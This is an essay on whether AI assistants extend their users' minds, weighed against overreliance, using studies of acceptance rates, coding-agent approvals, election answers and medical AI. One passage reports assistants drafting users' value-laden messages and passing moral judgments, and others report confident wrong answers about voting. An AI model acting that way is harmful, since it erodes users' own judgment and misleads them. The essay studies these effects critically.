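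The sample is also biased in the other direction, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. This leaves out people who ask one question, read the answer and close the window, and they are the users who most resemble Otto with his notebook. Within the sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in only 3.2% of the conversations where they didn't refine its answers, compared with 17.9% of those where they did. Some of this difference is almost by definition, since questioning an answer continues the conversation. But visible checking is probably rarest in quick lookups.

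Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed a much larger sample, 1.5 million Claude conversations, for signs that an assistant might be weakening its users' control over their own judgments and actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some cases, Claude wrote complete personal messages on matters involving the user's values, and users appeared to send them word for word. In others, it passed firm moral judgment on people who weren't in the conversation. The potential for weakened control became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it.

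The low rate is compatible with the high acceptance rates in the experiments, because Sharma and colleagues counted only severe cases of something worse than unchecked acceptance. A user who accepts Claude's figure for the boiling point of ethanol without checking it has endorsed it automatically, but she hasn't lost any control over her life. Their study is more useful for showing where unchecked acceptance matters most. When an assistant tells a user that her sister has treated her badly, she can't check this by looking up a fact and would have to think again about her sister. The conversations can't show whether she did that before sending the message the assistant drafted, which is presumably why the researchers say only that users *appear* to use such scripts verbatim.

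### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until recently, by default it asked the user for permission before each action, so there are records of users approving or rejecting a very large number of its proposed actions.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent stops.

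Anthropic interprets this as experienced users still supervising the agent, but doing so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported the same figures under a heading with the words "don't intervene much more often" about experienced users. That seems a little harsh, since the rate nearly doubled, but these users still let about nine turns in ten run without interruption. Not every interruption is a correction, either. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step herself.

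The rise in automatic approval may reflect which users stay as well as how users change. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and those who found they couldn't trust it have presumably stopped.

Users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they check, because most of the commands are probably safe, and a user who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. The permission settings users choose in advance are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

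Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline is the clearest sign in any of the studies that scrutiny wears off with repetition. The dangerous command was no harder to recognise late in a session, but by then testers had approved more harmless ones.

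The 13.6% figure calls for some caution. Anthropic published it to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on its subscription plans in August 2026. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't have damaged anything they cared about. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, but they also approve about 97% of the requests they see, and it would be surprising if the same fatigue never affected them.

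Approving a step is different from believing a claim. The endorsement condition is about information, such as the address in Otto's notebook. A user who lets an agent run a command may believe only that the command is probably fine, and may not know what it does. She may also be postponing judgment because she plans to test the finished program and can undo the changes if it fails. Approval rates can therefore be very high even when users believe very little of what the agent tells them.

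A user can also accept an agent's output without leaving an approval record. An agent usually finishes by reporting what it has done, and the user can believe that report without checking it or clicking on anything. Believing the report is much more like Otto reading his notebook than approving a command is.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found a similar division. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Some of the rejected plans may have been good ones that made the user realise she wanted something else, but she had to read the plan to find that out. The same people who barely look at commands evidently do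 read plans.

### What people report and remember

Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers how carefully they had thought on 936 occasions when they used generative AI. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), people who had more confidence in the AI thought less critically.

This fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI were more likely to follow its errors, and extends the pattern from puzzles to real work. It doesn't show that confidence causes people to think less, because they may be confident in the AI mainly when a task is easy and needs less thought. Self-reports may also miss the most automatic cases, since someone who accepts an answer without a second thought has nothing to notice at the time and little to remember later.

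Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. The people who used the language model felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83% of them couldn't accurately quote from what they had just written. Brain connectivity, a measure of how coordinated activity is across different regions, was lower in people who had more help.

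This evidence is weak. If the three groups were equal in size, the 83% is 15 people out of 18. A comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documents problems in the study's analysis and reporting, and Margondai and colleagues treat its results as suggestive at most. Even if the results are sound, they don't measure whether people checked the output. A writer could consider every sentence a model offers carefully, accept it for good reasons, and still be unable to repeat it ten minutes later.

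The two main results seem to point in opposite directions for the extended mind thesis. Poor recall is what we would expect if the writers had treated the model as a memory outside their heads, since Otto keeps a notebook so that he doesn't have to remember what is in it. But Otto also treats the notebook's contents as his own, while the writers didn't feel that way about their essays and seem to have known that much of the work wasn't theirs.

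Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own, but their evidence is indirect. In the first experiment, people who had the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, and the ratings did not fall reliably among those who had received more wrong answers. But people can feel sure of an answer because they think it is theirs or because they think the chatbot is clever. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask participants a few days later which answers had been their own. Shaw and Nave tested people in a single session.

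### Which users and which tasks

When people consulted an assistant that was wrong, or saw a plainly dangerous request, they accepted the answer or request 58% to 86% of the time. Some would have made the same mistake alone, and others had doubts but set them aside, so the rate of automatic acceptance is lower. It is probably still high, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why money and feedback helped people catch so many more errors, or why testers missed more dangerous commands as they saw more harmless ones.

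Automatic acceptance seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the user. Programmers who approve nearly every command reject more than a third of plans, and Claude's users question a finished document less often than an ordinary answer. People check most closely where they already have a view about what they want, and mostly accept details they have no view on, such as the exact wording of a command. Trust in AI makes acceptance more likely. Experience has mixed effects, since experienced coding users approve more in advance but also interrupt more.

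People may usually accept output automatically even if they can be induced to check it. Otto would presumably look harder at his notebook if someone paid him for each mistake he found. The endorsement condition rules out only *usual* scrutiny, and many users of AI assistants appear to meet this condition for at least some of what they do.

None of these studies tested the use closest to Otto's, asking an assistant for something in one's own saved notes. The experiments used puzzles, articles, travel plans and commands that came from outside sources. A person may trust an answer more if it supposedly comes from her own notes, because she thinks she has already checked it. Or she may spot a mistake sooner, because she half remembers what she wrote. An experiment could test this by changing one address in people's notes, with their permission, and counting how many of them go to the wrong address.

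## Is automatic endorsement the same thing as overreliance?

Many people usually accept what an assistant tells them without checking it, at least for some tasks. This habit helps the assistant qualify as part of their minds, but it also looks like overreliance. If the two are the same, the following argument seems to work:

1. A user either usually scrutinises what an assistant tells her or she doesn't.
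2. If she does, she doesn't endorse its output automatically, so the assistant is not part of her mind.
3. If she doesn't, she accepts its output whether it is right or wrong, so she is overrelying on it.
4. Overrelying on an assistant is a bad way to use it.
5. So an assistant is part of someone's mind only if she uses it badly.

The conclusion is compatible with the extended mind thesis, which doesn't require the parts of a mind to be good. But it has the odd implication that a company would make its users' minds smaller by teaching them to check answers.

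Margondai and colleagues make a shorter version of the argument. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, they note, but language models tend to express confidence whether or not they are right. In a 2024 study they cite, by Xiong and colleagues, models mostly rated their confidence between 80% and 100% regardless of their accuracy. Margondai and colleagues infer that people shouldn't automatically endorse such output, so a language model that is used well fails the endorsement condition and "is consulted, not extended".

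The paper later says that generative AI fails the condition because it is "too capable to be automatically endorsed". This is puzzling, because a pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than its owner, and the owner is right not to check it. The paper gives a better reason earlier, which is that a model's confident tone doesn't help its user tell good answers from bad ones.

### What Clark asks of Otto

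Clark's version of the condition requires only "more-or-less" automatic endorsement, so a person can check a source occasionally and still meet it. "Memento's Revenge" elaborates on the condition in a reply to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who objected that people can tamper with notebooks and other tools in public space, so their owners have to be more cautious with them than with their own memories. Clark answers that people are often not cautious about what they perceive. Viewers of a film clip can miss large changes in a scene while they attend to something else, and Clark thinks this is because the brain relies on the scene to store the details. For Clark, the condition depends on how a person treats a source, so Otto must not feel that he has to "check and double-check" his notebook. If someone began altering the entries, and Otto noticed and became cautious, the notebook would stop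 being part of his mind.

Clark adds that Otto might become suspicious by mistake, like someone who starts to believe that aliens are putting thoughts into her head. So the notebook meets the condition only if Otto trusts it, whether or not it is accurate. Overreliance depends on whether his trust fits the notebook's accuracy, so the two can't be the same thing. They could still occur together in nearly everyone who uses an assistant, depending on how often assistants are wrong and how much their errors matter.

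### Three numbers

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also defines overreliance as relying on a system more than its capabilities warrant, but mentions that earlier research commonly counts any adoption of a wrong output as overreliance. Suppose a user accepts a hundred answers and one is wrong. She has overrelied once by the common definition, but she may not have overrelied at all by the paper's definition, because accepting answers from such an accurate source may be sensible.

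A small model helps to separate the habit from the error. Let *r* be the share of the assistant's outputs that are correct, *c* the chance that the user accepts a correct output, and *w* the chance that she accepts a wrong one. The share of the outputs she accepts that are wrong is then

(1 − *r*)*w* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*w*).

Automatic endorsement means that *c* and *w* are both close to 1, but *r* can have any value. If *c* and *w* are exactly 1, the formula reduces to 1 − *r*, so her beliefs are as accurate as the assistant. The table shows the result for some other users.

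| User | *c* | *w* | Wrong share of accepted outputs, *r* = 0.99 | Wrong share of accepted outputs, *r* = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Accepts at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment | 0.927 | 0.798 | 0.9% | 12.3% |
| Accepts at the rates in their reward-and-feedback condition | 0.922 | 0.577 | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| Checks carefully (invented figures) | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 3.2% |

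The rates from Shaw and Nave are only illustrative, since people may be better or worse at spotting errors outside puzzles. But the table suggests that half-hearted checking achieves little. Someone who rejected half of all answers at random, with *c* and *w* both at 0.5, would end up with the same share of errors as someone who accepted everything. Scrutiny makes a person's beliefs more accurate only if it lowers *w* by a larger proportion than *c*. A person can therefore fail the endorsement condition and still overrely, as did the participant in Liu and colleagues' study who argued with the chatbot about its survival ranking and then gave in.

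Whether a user should check an answer depends on how long the check takes and how much an error would matter, as well as on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose a check takes *k* minutes and always finds the truth, and acting on a wrong answer sets the user back the equivalent of *L* minutes. If the assistant's accuracy is *r*, she loses an average of (1 − *r*)*L* minutes per unchecked answer, so a check is worthwhile only if *L* is greater than *k*/(1 − *r*). A two-minute check is therefore worthwhile at 99% accuracy only if an error would set her back more than three hours and twenty minutes, but at 86% accuracy the threshold is about 14 minutes.

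Someone who asks a 99% accurate assistant how long a film lasts, and believes the answer, meets the endorsement condition without overrelying. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a similar view of calculators, that losing speed at mental arithmetic is arguably less of a concern because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They don't think the same defence works for language models in general, because the models aren't yet reliable enough across the things people ask of them.

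### Asking a chatbot how to vote

The lower figure, 0.86, comes from a test of real assistants before the 2026 US midterm elections. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, and most of those users wanted information, such as how to register.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services that used questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. If a voter asks five such questions, about registration, deadlines, identification, her polling place and its opening hours, and errors are independent, she has a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. With an assistant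 that was right 99% of the time, she would have a 5% chance.

Many of the errors were harmless, though. According to Gardner, 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example by making her miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. If only those count as wrong, *r* rises to about 0.94, and checking is worthwhile only if an error would be more than about 17 times as bad as the effort of checking. Spending two minutes on an election office's website is then worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than 34 minutes to avoid losing her vote, as most people who plan to vote probably would.

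Error rates also varied widely between assistants. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on Claude's website.

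Other tests produced worse results. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. What an incomplete answer does say may be correct, so this figure doesn't translate directly into a value for *r*. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. This kind of test counts a long answer with one small mistake as a failure, although the user may need only a part that is right. By any of these measures, a voter shouldn't accept a registration deadline from an average assistant without checking it.

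An assistant's accuracy can also change while its user's habits stay the same. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now had access to voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. If this made its answers about voting more accurate, someone who never checked them was overrelying less at the end of October than at the beginning.

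### How often models guess

Whether a user can reasonably accept answers unchecked also depends on what an assistant does when it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models give a wrong answer to a factual question when they could have declined to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

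The rate counts only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so 59% does not mean that Astra's answers are wrong 59% of the time. Suppose that two models each answer half of a user's questions correctly. With a guessing rate of 59%, a model gives her about 80 answers to every 100 questions and 50 of them are right, so *r* is 0.63. With a rate of 4%, it gives her 52 answers and *r* is 0.96. If both models can answer 98% of the questions correctly, only about 1.2% of the answers are wrong at the higher guessing rate and 0.1% at the lower. So accepting every answer could be reckless with one model and fairly safe with another when the questions are hard, and hardly matter when they are easy.

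These figures also weaken Margondai and colleagues' starting premise that models don't know the limits of their knowledge. They based it on studies from 2024 and 2025, and by late 2026 it was much truer of some leading models than of others.

### When checking makes things worse

Margondai and colleagues also call automatic endorsement the dominant failure of human-AI teams, but the evidence they cite is more mixed. In one study, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. In another, by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists gave correct AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their average performance.

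In a study of medical diagnosis by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it would apparently have done much better if they had accepted its answers. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern, though mostly with older and simpler systems. The combination of person and AI did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

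In terms of the model, these doctors and radiologists had too low a value of *c*. They rejected or ignored correct outputs, which is underreliance. If an assistant is more accurate than its user and she can't tell its errors from its correct answers, she will be right most often by accepting everything. A person who accepts answers automatically may therefore be using the assistant better than one who insists on judging each answer herself. Accepting everything still isn't necessarily safe, because one missed tumour can matter more than many correct diagnoses of minor conditions.

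### Does Inga check her memory?

Inga's memory sometimes gets things wrong too. Clark notes that an experimenter could give someone a false memory of the colour of a car in an accident, while the same trick wouldn't change an entry in Otto's notebook. If automatically accepting information from a fallible source were always overreliance, people would constantly overrely on their own memories. It would then follow that Inga's memory is part of her mind only because she uses it badly, which is hard to believe.

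Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues that Inga doesn't automatically endorse what she remembers. Her brain stores many things that she never accepted, and changes them in storage, so she needs a way to decide which memories to trust when they come to mind. The processes that do this, called metamemory, use cues such as how detailed a memory is, which helps to show where it came from, and how easily it comes to mind. People reject many of the memories they retrieve, so Michaelian suggests a weaker condition, that the person determines whether to accept what she retrieves and trusts at least some of it. Otto would meet this condition because he chooses to accept everything. A user who checked an assistant's answers and accepted most of them would meet it too.

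Michaelian argues that biological memory mainly constructs useful representations, while a notebook preserves information unchanged, and so doesn't conclude that Otto's notebook is a kind of memory. Michaelian regards this as compatible with the extended mind thesis, since a notebook could be part of someone's mind without being memory. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, similarly objects that the Otto story treats Inga's memory as if it were a notebook, and suggests that remembering may be better understood as a kind of action.

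Clark could reply that metamemory is not what he means by critical scrutiny. Inga may filter her memories quickly and without noticing, which is quite different from weighing another person's opinion. This reply seems right, and it limits how much Michaelian's point helps someone who consciously checks an assistant's answers, because she is treating the assistant more like another person than like her own memory.

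A user might instead filter an assistant's answers as lightly as Inga filters her memories. But the same cues, speed and detail, would probably mislead the user, because an assistant can produce a wrong answer as quickly and in as much detail as a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people mistake polished style for reliability. If the user relied on these cues, *w* would be nearly as high as *c*, and the filter would barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

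### Extension without endorsement

Another reply is to drop the endorsement condition. *AI Extenders*, a 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, defines a cognitive extender as something outside the head that works closely with a person to support or improve her thinking, and whose benefit disappears when she no longer has it. Losing it may even leave her worse off than before she had it, if her own abilities have weakened. The definition doesn't mention endorsement. The paper's summary of Clark and Chalmers's requirements lists constancy, accessibility and *reliability*, so a condition on *r* replaces the one on *c* and *w*.

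The main example is translation. Someone who gives a whole novel to translation software and collects the result has outsourced the job, so the software doesn't extend her mind. Someone who studies the result and learns new ways to translate has taken the skill into her own head. The software extends a translator's mind if she works with it interactively, leaves the easy passages to it, translates herself the ones it is likely to get wrong, and corrects its mistakes. Together they may translate better than either could alone. She constantly scrutinises the output, so on this definition step 2 of the argument is false.

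Margondai and colleagues prefer this account for AI. They suggest distinguishing "constitutive extension", as with Otto's notebook, from "adaptive extension", in which the user's endorsement is calibrated instead of automatic. So although they deny that a well-used model meets the 1998 conditions, they allow that it could extend its user in the adaptive sense.

The definition is so permissive that Hernández-Orallo and Vold count even the sun as an extender for people who navigate by it. Without an endorsement condition, the definition also doesn't explain why a reference book that someone uses every day doesn't contain her beliefs. That may not matter for translating and drafting, which are processes rather than stored beliefs. A translator can question every sentence the software produces and still be thinking with it, but if she questioned every address in her notebook, it would be odd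 to say that she already believed them.

The definition also doesn't cover everything assistants now do. Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider lack of autonomy crucial to an extender, and would see a system that works on its own as a collaborator. If one of OpenAI's dots finds a refund and prepares the request by itself, it would probably not count as an extender for that task, however carefully its user checked the request.

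### Belief offloading

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe much the same pattern of acceptance, which they call belief offloading. They say a person offloads a belief when she comes to hold it partly because of what an AI system told her, reasons from it or acts on it, and keeps doing so over time and in other situations. They contrast this with ordinary cognitive offloading, such as saving passwords on a computer. They also link it to Clark and Chalmers, but stress that a belief is a commitment the person is answerable for, as well as stored information.

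In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a language model which supermarket to use, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. She shops there for months, and both she and other people come to see her as posh. Without the suggestion, she might have chosen ALDI, which is cheaper.

None of the three conditions is about whether the user checks what the model says. The newcomer could have read some reviews of Waitrose before going and still have offloaded the belief, provided the model's suggestion played a real part in forming it. Belief offloading also differs from Otto's case because by the last stage the newcomer holds the belief in her own head and no longer needs to ask the model, while Otto's belief stays in his notebook.

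The example also shows a limit of the *r*, *c* and *w* model. Waitrose isn't a wrong answer, so *r* has no clear value. The same is true when someone asks an assistant how to vote on a ballot measure. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding on ballot measures and judicial races than on better-known contests. A voter who accepts an assistant's suggestion without thinking may end up with an opinion that doesn't fit what she cares about, even if she acquires no false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance is harder to detect in such matters and may do more damage. Step 3 is more plausible here than for factual questions, because part of the user's task is to work out what she wants.

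### Where the argument holds

The main mistake is in step 3. A user who never checks the assistant's answers will accept any wrong ones, but this alone doesn't show that she relies on it too much. That also depends on how often it is wrong, how much harm its errors do, and whether she could catch them with reasonable effort. Step 2 is sound for stored beliefs if we accept Clark's version of the condition, but not for thinking processes such as translating or drafting.

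The argument mostly fails for a user's own notes, where the relevant question is whether the assistant reports them faithfully. If she wrote down the wrong address and the assistant repeats it, she has a false belief, like Twin Otto, but she hasn't overrelied on the assistant. She does overrely on it if she accepts its answers even though it often misses notes or fills gaps from its general knowledge. The argument also fails for easy factual questions where mistakes do little harm.

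It is sound for voting deadlines at the error rates Gardner reports, but it makes little difference there. Someone who asks about a deadline once every two years doesn't meet the constancy condition, so the assistant isn't part of her mind for that purpose, whether or not she checks its answers.

The argument matters most for people who constantly consult an assistant about things it often gets wrong and where mistakes do serious harm. One of them may be the user who relied on ChatGPT for medical advice because they lacked money and quick access to doctors. Never checking the advice may bring the assistant closer to being part of that user's mind, but it is also dangerous. Still, when the only good check is a doctor the user can't afford, accepting the advice may be better than guessing.

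## Can someone trust an assistant without thinking and still notice when it fails?

It may be sensible for a person to use an assistant without ever checking its answers, as long as it stays accurate. But its accuracy can change without warning, for instance when a provider switches the underlying model, and she may start asking about subjects it was never good at. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who has stopped checking could notice either problem.

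### Tools that drop out of attention

During skilled use of a tool, the user stops noticing the tool and attends only to the task. Philosophers call this phenomenal transparency. In Martin Heidegger's example, a skilled carpenter thinks about the nail and hardly notices the hammer. In Maurice Merleau-Ponty's, a blind person who is used to a cane feels the kerb at its tip and pays no attention to the handle. Many interface designers now treat transparency as a goal.

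Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, argues that designers should sometimes resist that goal when a tool contains AI. Wheeler starts from a 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, who trained a neural network to recognise cars in pictures. When they changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, the network stopped recognising the cars. Wheeler infers that such networks may classify things differently from the people who use them. If someone wore a display that ran on one, and had stopped noticing the display, its odd classifications could influence her without her knowledge. If the display were also part of her mind, Wheeler thinks those classifications would count among her unconscious beliefs, and that other people could judge her morally for acting on them.

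Wheeler proposes keeping some AI tools noticeable so that users have a better chance of catching errors. If only transparent tools, the ones people use without noticing them, can be part of a mind, this means giving up the tool's place in the user's mind. The tool would instead support the user's thinking from outside, which is the embedded cognition view.

A later paper, Wheeler's *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, looks for a "sweet spot" where a tool attracts some attention without interrupting the task. Road signs do this, since a driver notices them and can doubt them without stopping the car. Wheeler's other example is a device that Kalnikaitė and colleagues (2013) clipped to supermarket trolleys. Its coloured lights showed how far a product had travelled and whether it was organic. Shoppers said it didn't disturb them, although it slowed them down. Wheeler takes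 the slowing as a sign that they could assess the information, but they may have slowed down only because lights take time to read.

One problem with applying the remedy to AI assistants is that keeping a tool noticeable may not stop it from being part of the user's mind. In *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, Smart, Andrada and Clowes deny that a tool must be transparent (unnoticed in use) to extend the mind. Otto's case seems to support them, since he has to find the page in his notebook and read it.

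The other, more serious problem is that making a tool less transparent doesn't stop its user from automatically endorsing its answers. Someone can read every word of a reply without wondering whether it is true. A chatbot is already about as noticeable as a tool can be, because its user types a question and reads the reply. Wheeler accepts that devices people talk to, such as Siri and Alexa, are less likely to disappear from experience than a head-mounted display. Yet the participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments opened a chatbot, read its wrong answers and mostly adopted them.

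### Saira's earpiece

Naeem and Hauser (2024) reply to Wheeler in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* that a person can use a tool transparently and still notice when it goes wrong. Their main example is EarSpeak, an imaginary earpiece that names the objects in front of its wearer. Saira, who is blind, has worn one for a year and no longer notices the voice. If asked, she would say she was simply aware of a door ahead. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether speech can become transparent, but their argument would work equally well with a device that communicated by touch.

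They first point out that many unreliable tools never become transparent. Amna buys an early EarSpeak that fails to mention closed doors. She keeps walking into them, has to watch the device constantly, and decides to return it. This is reassuring about mistakes that hurt at once and have an obvious cause, but a user whose assistant gives her the wrong date for a battle may never find out.

Amna could also keep the device and learn to believe EarSpeak when it speaks and conclude nothing when it is silent. With practice, she would follow this rule without effort. Her way of using the device would then be reliable even though the device is not, and Naeem and Hauser argue that this is enough. A user of an AI assistant could similarly trust it about spreadsheet formulas and ignore it about voting deadlines. That rule would be harder to apply than Amna's, because silence is easy to recognise,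 whereas an assistant's good and bad answers look much the same.

Finally, a user can notice a transparent tool again when it fails. When Saira stands in her kitchen and EarSpeak doesn't mention the table she knows is there, she realises that the device is at fault. Similarly, a person who glimpses a lion in a dark city street distrusts her eyes, which she normally doesn't think about. Saira is also a computer engineer, so she can examine EarSpeak's code, and could even do so while wearing the device. Wheeler allows that a person can likewise observe her own brain while using it, by watching its activity on a biofeedback device.

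### Incorporating a process and integrating it

Naeem and Hauser distinguish two things that can happen when a person takes up a new tool. The process of using it may become part of her mind, so that she forms beliefs with it as she does with her eyes or memory. She may also *epistemically integrate* the process, which means that she would notice if it stopped being reliable. Wheeler worries about someone for whom the process has become part of her mind but who wouldn't notice if it became unreliable. A process can be epistemically integrated only if it forms beliefs and is reliable to begin with.

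The condition is about what the person *would* notice, so she can meet it even if nothing has ever gone wrong. It also doesn't require her to catch every mistake. Naeem and Hauser discuss a vision system that would mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign if someone made tiny changes to the sign. If such tampering is rare, the driver's process is still reliable and she has nothing to notice. If it becomes common, they say, we can't expect individual drivers to detect it, and the law should protect the signs.

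A person can reach epistemic integration by two routes. On the reflective route, she learns what makes the tool reliable and uses this to recognise when it isn't. Saira reads about EarSpeak's training data and updates before she relies on it, so she knows what sort of fault to expect. Few users could do this with a language model, because even its developers often can't explain why it gives a particular answer. A user can still learn how accurate it tends to be from experts or from its track record.

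A person can take the non-reflective route without understanding the tool. She uses it for a long time, its outputs mix with her other beliefs, and she draws further conclusions from them. If the tool starts to fail, its outputs eventually clash with her other beliefs and she senses that something is wrong. Naeem and Hauser say that this route is slower, and a rough calculation suggests how slow it could be. Suppose a user asks an assistant ten factual questions a day and can spot one wrong answer in ten. If 1% of the answers are wrong, she notices an error about once every 100 days. If the error rate rises to 5%, she notices one about every 20 days, and it would probably take her a couple of months to be sure that anything had changed. If she could spot half of the wrong answers, the same rise would take her from noticing one error every 20 days to one every four days, and she would suspect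 a problem within about two weeks.

### What Faiza doesn't know

How many errors a person can spot depends on what she already knows that could count against a mistaken belief or its source. Epistemologists call such knowledge a defeater. A rebutting defeater counts against the belief itself. Naeem and Hauser imagine a cardiologist whose surgical AI suggests cutting an important vein. She suspects the AI because she has learned over many years to handle that vein with great care. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the source of a belief. If a calculator's display flickers, its owner has a reason to distrust the result even if she doesn't know the right answer.

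Naeem and Hauser expect an expert to integrate a specialist tool quickly because she has many rebutting defeaters in her own field, and they suggest restricting such tools to experts. But they concede that this won't work for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer almost anyone's questions on almost anything. In their example, Faiza asks one how deep-sea creatures get their energy. She knows that the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that they get it directly from sunlight, but she would probably believe that they eat certain rocks. Even a well-read person might believe this, since some deep-sea microbes do live on chemicals from rock.

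This is a large concession. Like Faiza, people often ask an assistant about something because they don't know much about it. Naeem and Hauser also say that AI systems prone to many subtle errors should be designed to stay noticeable while people use them. If general assistants are prone to such errors, the two sides largely agree about what to do with them.

The example leaves out that Faiza can check the assistant on subjects she knows. If she is a nurse, she may catch it making mistakes about drug doses, which gives her an undercutting defeater for what it says about the deep sea. But she has to make the connection, and errors in one subject are only a rough guide to errors in another. If the assistant does well on nursing, she could also end up trusting it more on marine biology than she should.

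### Do experts notice?

Naeem and Hauser's cardiologist is invented, but researchers have tested real doctors with faulty advice. A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) comes close to testing epistemic integration, because the supposed AI system was reliable at first and then became less so. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The suggestions were right for the first 10 and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

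When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and the very experienced 45.5%, compared with about 80% for all three groups when it was right. Expertise helped a good deal, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong, even though they had plenty of rebutting defeaters in this field. However, Naeem and Hauser's non-reflective route requires a long period of use, and ten mammograms falls far short of that.

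More exposure doesn't necessarily help, though. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) experiments, physicians treated fictional patients, some of whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly sensitive to a drug. Most gave the labelled patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, even though they could see how the patients responded. A doctor who treats one group more often will see more recoveries after treatment in that group, which may make a false label look true. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinions of its reliability made no detectable difference. General scepticism about AI apparently isn't enough to make someone notice a particular error.

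Someone who trusts an assistant without thinking is supposed to feel that something is wrong when it fails, and a drop in confidence would be one sign of that feeling. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence didn't vary with the system's accuracy. This suggests that, at least on average, wrong suggestions didn't feel any different to the clinicians from right ones.

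*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial of the medical language model AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model usually identified these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall than those of cardiologists working alone.

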